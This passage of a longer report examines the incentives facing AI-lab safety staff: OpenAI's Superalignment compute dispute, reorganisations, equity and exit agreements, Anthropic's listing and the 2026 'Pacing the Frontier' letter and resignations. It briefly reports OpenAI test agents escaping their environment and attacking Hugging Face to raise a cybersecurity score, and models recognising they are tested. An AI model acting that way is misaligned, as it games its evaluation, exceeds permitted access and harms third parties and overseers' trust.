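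A team that depends on management for its resources needs someone senior to argue for it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough influence to do so. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when he voted as a board member to dismiss Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never went back to work. One source disagreed about the timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, even a co-founder with a board seat could not get the team the compute OpenAI had publicly promised.

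A more precise promise would have helped. OpenAI could have named the team as the recipient, stated how many chip-hours it would get each year, and published how many it delivered. The team would still have depended on management, but if management had refused it the computing power, outsiders could have seen that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

### The later reorganisations

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. He also saw a case for the change, because colleagues can send warnings to a separate safety team and then forget them.

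The merger also made it harder to hold OpenAI to its promise. While the team existed, people could compare the computing power it received with the percentage the company had published. After its members were spread across the research organisation, outsiders had no obvious way to measure how much computing power went to safety.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person). In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

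Mission Alignment does not seem to have been Superalignment's successor, although TNW calls it that. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Superalignment had more than three times as many people and did technical research. TNW's August 2026 count of the safety structures that OpenAI had taken apart left out Mission Alignment and included the preparedness team, which OpenAI says it never disbanded. The number of safety teams that OpenAI has closed therefore depends on the source, but its safety staff have clearly had to adjust to new managers and structures several times in little more than two years. The Financial Times reported that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

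Since a reshuffle in July 2026, the leads for each kind of risk have reported to Saachi Jain, whom OpenAI now calls its head of safety, and the safety teams as a whole have reported to Mia Glaese. The board's safety committee is outside this chain of command. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, which TNW calls a narrower and probably harder job.

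Glaese runs both research and safety, so a safety lead who wants more chips or other resources must ask an executive who also allocates them to work that makes models more capable.

### What the employer gains from safety research

Safety research can also make money for the company. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, because a model trained this way responds to a request instead of just continuing the text.

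Safety research also helps companies recruit. OpenAI used its Superalignment announcement partly as a job advertisement, urging machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to the field. The promise of 20% of the company's compute would have appealed to researchers who needed chips for their experiments.

If these benefits determine what companies study, companies should publish most on the subjects that help their business. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides some evidence on this. The researchers collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, using the companies' websites and an online archive of research papers. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if it dealt with making AI systems less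 likely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They then read the titles and abstracts of these 80 papers and put each in whichever of 11 categories fitted best.

Human feedback accounted for 31 papers. Another 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a model's internal numbers to work out how it reaches its answers. Ten were on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unusual situations, and nine were on safety evaluations. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them. Delaney and colleagues found one paper on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it. They found none on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and none on controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust.

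The review also assesses whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback and robustness does well on these criteria, since customers want helpful and reliable models. Research to stop models from seeking power does badly. It could make them less useful as agents that pursue a goal on their own, and there were only three papers on it.

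Interpretability fits the pattern less well. Customers hardly notice it and it benefits products only indirectly, yet it had the second-largest number of papers. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than general business incentives do. They also say that interpretability helps companies hire technical staff and may prepare them for future rules. Because there are so many possible benefits, almost any research can be given a commercial reason after the fact, so the match between incentives and papers is only moderate evidence that incentives determine what companies research.

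Counting papers has other weaknesses. Companies may keep some work secret to avoid helping attackers or competitors, and a paper that took two people a month counts the same as one that took 20 people a year. The categories are also broad. The review discusses Superalignment's paper on weaker and stronger models in the same category, human feedback, as techniques that already improve chatbots. According to the review, companies are likely to concentrate on the techniques that are ready to use, because those bring benefits sooner. A company could therefore publish many papers on human feedback while giving very little support to the long-range research that Superalignment was set up to do.

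Some of the review's gaps look different since July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing tests worked together to break out of their test environment and attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source AI. Delaney and colleagues had not expected companies to gain much more incentive to study how AI systems interact. Such an attack gives them more incentive because it damages a company's reputation and attracts regulators.

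OpenAI also says that it invests heavily in "monitorability", or keeping a model's reasoning open to checks by people or other software. This is close to the category on controlling untrusted models, which was empty in 2024. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces an October 2026 statement in which the company described monitorability as a longstanding core part of its research and agreed that preserving it would take a commitment from the whole industry. That suggests that OpenAI expects monitorability to have drawbacks, since a company would not need its competitors' cooperation to make its own products better.

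Safety research can benefit the public even when a company profits from it. Car makers sell more cars by making them safer, and passengers benefit too. But companies have less reason to reduce dangers that are expensive to fix and that customers can't see. Commercial incentives can be a problem even in popular kinds of safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to design evaluations that their own models will pass, and recommend that governments and philanthropists fund evaluation research regardless of how much companies fund.

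### Perceived and actual safety

Some critics think in-house safety work can leave the public worse off. They argue that today's general-purpose models are too open-ended for anyone to make properly safe, so a safety team can do little about the real danger. But they say the team can reassure customers, investors and governments, who might otherwise have forced the company to slow down.

Suppose a model has a 10 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and a safety team reduces this to 8 in 1,000. Without the team, alarmed regulators would have required changes that reduced it to 5 in 1,000. The public is then less safe than it would have been without the team, even though the team's work made the model safer. This can happen only if regulators are willing to act when there is no safety team and the team's existence is enough to stop them. Both conditions are hard to establish.

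David Robinson's account gives the critics some support. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote after resigning in 2026 that the company was not taking the care he believed was needed. He criticised its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

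One reply is that outsiders can rarely tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one, so a researcher who does the job better improves actual safety while hardly affecting how safe the company looks. This is a good answer for someone deciding how hard to work, but a weaker one for someone deciding whether a company's safety team should exist at all. Another reply is that honest safety work sometimes causes alarm. A team that reports a dangerous capability makes its company look less safe, if the company lets it publish.

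Looking safe may also matter less commercially than the critics assume. OpenAI lost the leaders of Superalignment amid very bad publicity, and two years later its annualized revenue exceeded $40 billion. Many things contributed to that growth, but there is no obvious sign that customers left over the treatment of a safety team. Regulators and potential recruits probably follow such matters more closely.

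Defenders of in-house work also point out that companies use its methods. Developers train their chatbots with human feedback, for example, though critics can reasonably answer that a polite chatbot looks safer than it is. Delays are better evidence, because the company gives something up when it delays a model. OpenAI said in response to Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. In early August 2026 it slowed work on its next model because of the model's ability to attack computer systems, which TNW says had reached the level that OpenAI calls critical.

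Robinson had helped draft the preparedness framework, which is meant to identify that kind of danger, so safety staff may deserve some of the credit for the delay. But OpenAI had not said who made the decision, and its managers had their own reasons to be careful after the attack on Hugging Face.

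## Shares, exit agreements and the OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days. The board ran the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, had no duty to put investors' returns first and could remove the chief executive without anyone's permission, but it still needed employees to run the company.

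Many of the safety staff sided with Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss him, signed the letter and wrote that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI". Lilian Weng, who worked on safety systems, was among the first to sign. Jan Leike wrote publicly that the board should resign. Only 23 employees did not sign, and Superalignment alone had about 25 members, so many other safety researchers probably signed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

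### Why the staff signed

Money is the obvious explanation for why employees signed. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. After Altman's dismissal, the press reported that the sale was in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024, after he had returned. However, OpenAI had about doubled its staff during 2023, so many of the people who signed had been there for less than a year and had little or nothing to sell. They might still have cared about what their shares would be worth later.

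Loyalty probably mattered as well. Several employees, including Mira Murati, posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people". According to Fortune (2023), the signatories also complained that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations against Altman. An employee with no shares and no affection for Altman could honestly have concluded that the directors were incompetent.

Peer pressure to sign must have grown during the day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. Anyone still undecided that evening risked being one of a few dozen people missing from the list, with Altman quite likely to return as their boss. The late signatures are therefore weaker evidence than the early ones of what people thought.

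Fear that the company would collapse grew in the same way. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that unless Altman and Greg Brockman came back there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Once 500 people had threatened to leave, this was a reasonable forecast, even for someone who thought the board was right. Safety staff also had to worry that if everybody moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same models with no non-profit board above them. A researcher might have signed solely to prevent that, or solely to protect her shares.

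No one can tell from the letter how many people acted on each motive. Fear of collapse seems the best explanation for the near-unanimity, because it gave people who disagreed about Altman the same reason to sign. The episode complicates the argument that safety staff have leverage over their employers because their skills are scarce. OpenAI's employees had great leverage that weekend, and they used it to reinstate a chief executive removed by the board that oversaw him.

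### How employee equity works

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. The company grants an employee shares, or rights to shares, which she earns gradually by staying, commonly over four years. This is called vesting. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants it. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* gives the example of an early Anthropic employee with options on 10,000 shares at 52 cents each. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic listed in November 2026, those options would bring a gain of about $825,000 before tax. With a restricted stock unit, the employee receives the share itself once she meets the conditions and doesn't have to buy it.

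Employees who leave normally keep the equity that has vested and lose the rest. Suppose a company grants a researcher 48,000 units that vest evenly over 48 months, and she leaves after 18. At $83 per unit, she keeps 18,000 units worth about $1.5 million and loses 30,000 worth about $2.5 million. Companies often make new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so an employee may always have unvested units to lose by leaving.

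OpenAI has loosened its vesting rules slightly, telling staff that it would drop a rule under which nothing vested in the first six months, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Its stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Employees mostly wait for the company to organise a sale, often called a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares at a set price. Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) lists OpenAI's recent tender offers. Anthropic's 2025 sale appears in The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and its 2026 sale in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

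| Sale | Amount | Price | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | Company valued at $157 billion | Outside investors bought the shares |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Company valued at $61.5 billion | At least two years' service; up to 20% of a person's shares, capped at $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Company valued at $500 billion | Shares held for at least two years; capped at $30 million a person |
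| Anthropic, April 2026 | About $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share | Open to selected shareholders, including current and former employees |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | Company valued at $852 billion | OpenAI bought the shares itself, from current and former employees |

More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The company decides when a sale happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell, so former employees with vested shares still depend on it to sell them.

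### The exit agreements

In May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike left, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was using vested equity to keep former employees quiet. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of Piper's report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. One termination letter gave the employee 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their equity units.

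People who resign ordinarily lose their unvested shares. Under these terms, they also stood to lose pay they had already earned unless they promised to stay silent for life.

Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, which set out conditions that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse because he was responsible for what he signed.

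OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's equity, but this is a weak defence. If the threat made everyone who feared losing their shares sign and keep quiet, OpenAI would have had nobody to punish.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence. According to TIME, he believed that his refusal was costing him millions of dollars in equity. Most people who say they put safety before money never have to show it, but Kokotajlo was willing to lose that much just to be free to criticise OpenAI later, with no guarantee that his criticism would change anything.

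After the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would stop using the non-disparagement clauses and would not enforce the old ones. So Kokotajlo did not lose his equity by refusing to sign.

William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher who resigned in February 2024, still didn't feel safe after that. He had signed an exit agreement to keep the right to sell his equity, and he told TIME that he might never be able to access vested equity worth millions because he gave the interview. His caution was reasonable while the shares had no public market, since shares he couldn't sell would be of little use to him. He and Kokotajlo both signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to protect employees who raise safety concerns.

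### What speaking costs

A simple calculation shows how equity affects the decision to speak. Suppose a safety researcher thinks her company should delay a launch and is considering saying so in public. Let *q* be the chance that speaking changes the decision, and *V* the value she places on that change, expressed as the largest sum she would give up to be certain of it. Let *d* be the chance that speaking costs her the job, *E* the equity she would lose with it, and *C* the damage to the rest of her career. Speaking is worth it to her when

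*q* × *V* > *d* × (*E* + *C*).

The numbers here are invented for illustration. She thinks she has a 5% chance of changing the decision and a 30% chance of losing her job, and she puts the career damage at $800,000. The last column shows how much the delay must be worth to her to justify the risk of speaking.

| Equity at stake | Equity plus career | Expected loss from speaking | Value she must place on the delay |
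|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1 million | $300,000 | $6 million |
| $2 million | $2.8 million | $840,000 | $16.8 million |
| $20 million | $20.8 million | $6.24 million | $124.8 million |

For her to speak, her moral commitment has to outweigh the expected loss. If she has $200,000 of equity, most of that loss comes from her career, so protecting her shares would do little to make her speak, but if she has $20 million, nearly all of the loss comes from the shares. The larger amount is realistic. Exame's *De US$ 1 milhão a US$ 23 milhões* (2025) describes a senior software engineer who joined Anthropic in mid-2024 with stock worth about $1 million, which had grown to about $23 million by September 2025.

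The exit agreements also put more of a person's equity at risk. Suppose the researcher has $18 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested shares. She is in the middle row of the table if she can lose only the unvested shares, but in the bottom row if the company can cancel all her shares when she criticises it. In the bottom row, she must care more than seven times as much about the delay before she will speak. OpenAI's reversal therefore mattered a great deal to people who had been there long enough for most of their shares to vest.

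The chance of success matters as much as the money. If speaking had a 50% chance of changing the decision, the researcher with $20 million at stake would need to value the delay at only about $12.5 million. The staff who signed the November 2023 letter had advantages that a lone safety researcher with an unwelcome finding lacks. Together they were very likely to change the outcome, OpenAI couldn't dismiss nearly everyone, and the letter said that Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

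The calculation allows for the view that a launch which might kill thousands can't be weighed against anyone's shares. Someone who holds that view has an enormous *V* and should speak at any level of wealth. In practice she will rarely be sure that she has judged the danger correctly, and having $20 million at stake gives her a reason to find her doubts persuasive.

### Staff wealth in 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, raising about $81 billion. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held equity worth more than $1 million, some 2,800 held more than $10 million and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports both these figures and a much lower estimate by the research firm Sacra, that roughly 2,800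 current and former employees could have at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a lower valuation. Both firms used models because Anthropic's filing doesn't give individual holdings.

Many reports gave an average holding of about $44 million per employee. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* explains that this figure comes from multiplying 2.8 billion shares under options and stock units by $83 and dividing by 5,300 people. The average is easy to misread because it leaves out the cost of exercising the options and hides very large differences between early and late recruits. According to Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once the options vest. All these estimates date from around the listing, and the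 value of the holdings changes with the share price.

The filing also gives figures for how much staff would lose by leaving. At the end of September 2026 the options carried paper gains of about $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested and $46 billion had not. None of the 1.03 billion stock units, worth about $85 billion at the offer price, had met their service condition by the day of the listing. On these numbers, about three-fifths of the value of the options and units would disappear if everyone resigned at once. Employees would keep the shares they already own outright, which these figures exclude.

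Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that the cost of leaving had certainly discouraged departures, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. He is better placed to know what the shares are worth than why people stay. Employees who believe in the company or enjoy the work would also be slow to leave.

Anthropic's staff can't sell all their shares at once. Expansión's *La salida a bolsa de Anthropic generará nuevos multimillonarios* (2026) describes four steps to turn an option into cash: the employee waits for it to vest, waits for restrictions on selling to end, pays the exercise price and sells the share. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and may sell up to another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

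After that, most will have to sell through a 10b5-1 plan, in which the employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. US securities rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many of its staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Companies usually reserve such plans for senior executives. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, said the arrangement could let executives discuss sensitive information more openly with staff, because nobody could rush to trade on it. If so, safety staff may learn more about the company than under looser rules.

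Listing also weakens an employer's control over people who have left. The staged restrictions cover both current and former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Once the restrictions end, a former employee can sell her vested shares on the open market without waiting for an invitation. Saunders did not have that security, and OpenAI's former staff still don't, although the company included them in its August 2026 share sale. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but some reports suggest it may wait until 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

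On the other hand, criticism can cost everyone inside a company more money once its shares have a public price. If a researcher's warning made the shares fall by 5% from the offer price, Anthropic's staff would together lose about $11.6 billion on paper, or an average of $2.2 million each. Even colleagues who would never threaten her job might resent her for it.

### Whether wealth ties people down or frees them

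Shares that an employee hasn't yet earned or sold give her a reason to stay and to protect the share price. Money from shares she has already sold tends to make it easier for her to leave or speak out. Suppose two researchers would each lose $2 million in unvested shares by speaking out. One has $1 million in savings, and the other has $30 million from earlier sales. If each doubling of a person's wealth matters equally to her, the loss is about 17 times as serious for the first researcher as for the second. Yet the richer researcher looks as if she has more to protect, because she has gained so much from the company.

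This gives Anthropic's early employees the most financial freedom of anyone there, since they have had the most time to vest and the most chances to sell. Weinberg reports that many of them have become increasingly alarmed about advanced AI, and that some signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to lead an effort to pace its development. Recent recruits have more of their equity still to earn, but they sometimes leave anyway, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 before his shares had vested.

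If worried staff stay at Anthropic for the money, resignations should rise as employees sell more of their shares in 2027. The public shouldn't necessarily want this, because the employees who can best afford to leave can also best afford to object from inside.

Employees can also use their wealth to fund safety work elsewhere. Anthropic matches donations of shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, people hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company will add three for each one they give. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach about $53 billion. TechCrunch expected much of the money to go to AI safety research and to groups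 associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. The totals depend on the share price and on whether people keep their pledges. The money could also take years to arrive, because some of the shares may go into funds that pay out only when the donor recommends a recipient.

Donors who pledge their shares still have some stake in the company's success. An early employee who gives $10 million in shares sends $40 million to charity once Anthropic adds its contribution. If the share price halves before the transfer, the charities get $20 million. So even an employee who wants nothing for herself has a reason to avoid hurting the price, and she may find that reason harder to resist than greed because it seems moral to her.

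The organisations that receive the money will have a similar problem. A research group outside the labs can publish without a developer's permission, and with enough money it can hire people who would otherwise have worked for a developer. But if most of its budget comes from Anthropic shares, it will have to think about its donors before it calls for Anthropic to stop training a model, even though some of them may have donated in the hope that somebody would make such a call.

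## The 2026 letter on pacing AI and the resignations around it

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about slowing AI development, although many of them owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, who had signed it, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

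### The attack on Hugging Face and the letter

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents broke into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI later let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, examine its records of the attack.

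In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems might then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. These might include a way for one country to check that another is keeping an agreement. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

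*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that the letter had more than 1,000 signatures at its launch. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the same day, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

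Some of the signatories had been on opposite sides of earlier disputes. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI because he thought it neglected safety, signed the letter. So did Mark Chen, who had just placed OpenAI's safety teams under its head of research, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. According to The Decoder, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

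### What an endorsed letter can show

The letter carried little risk for employees at companies that supported it, although criticising one's industry in public is usually risky. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement across the field. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to Gold.

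Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival developers each rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 10: 6 if both slow down, 3 if both race, 8 for racing while the other slows down, and 1 for slowing down while the other races. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get a 3, although both would prefer the 6.

A safety researcher at one of these companies might rate her company and its rival both slowing down at 9, her company slowing alone at 4, her company racing alone at 2 and both racing at 0. She wants her company to slow down whatever its rival does. Her chief executive doesn't, but they can both sign a letter supporting a joint slowdown. They would disagree only if someone proposed that their own company go first. The letter didn't propose this, so it is poor evidence about whether safety staff want different things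 from their employers.

The wording was also broad enough for employees with very different views to sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy signed but opposed any permanent stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He said nobody would accept such mild language from engineers who disagreed about whether their bridge would collapse. The blogger thezvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

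Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated the share of each company's staff who signed by dividing the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The figures are rough, partly because some of Google's signatories work outside DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may worry more about AI than staff elsewhere, or they may have felt freer to sign because their chief executive had. About a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, so some people evidently saw a risk in signing even with their employers' approval.

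The letter may still have made later dissent easier. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An employee who worries about the speed of development may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone. After the letter, she knows that hundreds of colleagues share the worry, and they know that she does too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government, which would have required more of them than the letter did.

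Safety staff may also have influenced what the companies were willing to endorse. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* describes a letter that Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and two colleagues wrote after the company dismissed them in October. According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing". If that is right, a safety researcher's idea became company policy fairly quickly. The term was easier for a company to accept than "pause".

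Another staff letter of 2026 is better evidence of a conflict with employers than *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked a government to act. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on the military use of AI after Anthropic had rejected the US Department of War's terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that their companies were said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused, so the signatories were asking their employers to give up a contract.

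### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, and he was not on the safety staff. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises his interview with the Wall Street Journal.

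He found Anthropic's efforts genuine but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build such AI first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company and urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different terms, according to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

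Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. On a typical four-year schedule, staying those two months would have earned him about an eighth of his grant. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still held OpenAI shares, but these gave him little reason to exaggerate, since his warning was about both companies and a slowdown would probably hurt both.

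Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He had seen models recognise that they were being tested, which he described as a daily fact of the work. Mills calls him a whistleblower, but Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or hiding an incident. His main charge was a prediction about what competition would make the company do, which outsiders can assess almost as well as he can.

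Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for getting an AI system more capable than people to obey its creators. He thought the risk from current models was low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

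Few companies have senior employees who would write this about their own product. But Hubinger's estimate of the danger hardly challenged his employer, since Amodei himself puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Saying that the company had no plan took more independence. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop developing models whose risks it couldn't control, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise dominate the industry. Anyone who accepts that argument can agree with everything Hubinger said and still want Anthropic to keep developing AI.

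### Why other researchers left

Other researchers had left for different reasons. The table compares Coxon with two who resigned in February 2026 and two whose departures became public in September.

| Researcher | Job | Main objection | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | It is hard to make values govern what an organisation does | Turned to poetry |
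| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Explained her reasons in the New York Times |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | The race to build self-improving superintelligence | Left the industry |
| Joe Benton | Member of the safety team, Anthropic | Too little investment in safety, and a public that can't see the risks | Joined METR |
| Josh Engels | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | The dangers of increasingly capable systems | Moved into independent safety research |

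Hitzig had the most specific complaint. According to Scripps News, she argued that ChatGPT's users had confided in it about their health, relationships and careers, and that selling advertising based on those conversations would tempt OpenAI to influence people in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She feared that the company was repeating Facebook's mistake of trying to maximise the time people spend on its product. OpenAI could have met her objection by giving up the advertising revenue.

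Sharma's resignation letter was much vaguer. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, without naming a decision that Anthropic should reverse. The letter may have been entirely sincere, but it gave managers little to act on.

Benton left because of what people outside the companies can't find out. He argues in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wanted companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report accidents and near-misses, and meet minimum safety standards, with independent assessors checking that they did. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Engels, who had signed the July letter while at Google, was also moving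 into independent work.

Coxon objected to taking part in the race at all, so Anthropic could not have kept him by changing one of its products. Benton's demands were more practical, and Anthropic could have met several of them by itself. Benton's move also kept him in the field. A researcher who joins an outside evaluator gives up her influence inside the company but can still criticise it with expert knowledge, so she combines leaving and complaining, which Albert Hirschman treated as alternatives.

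### Where the staff's bargaining power comes from

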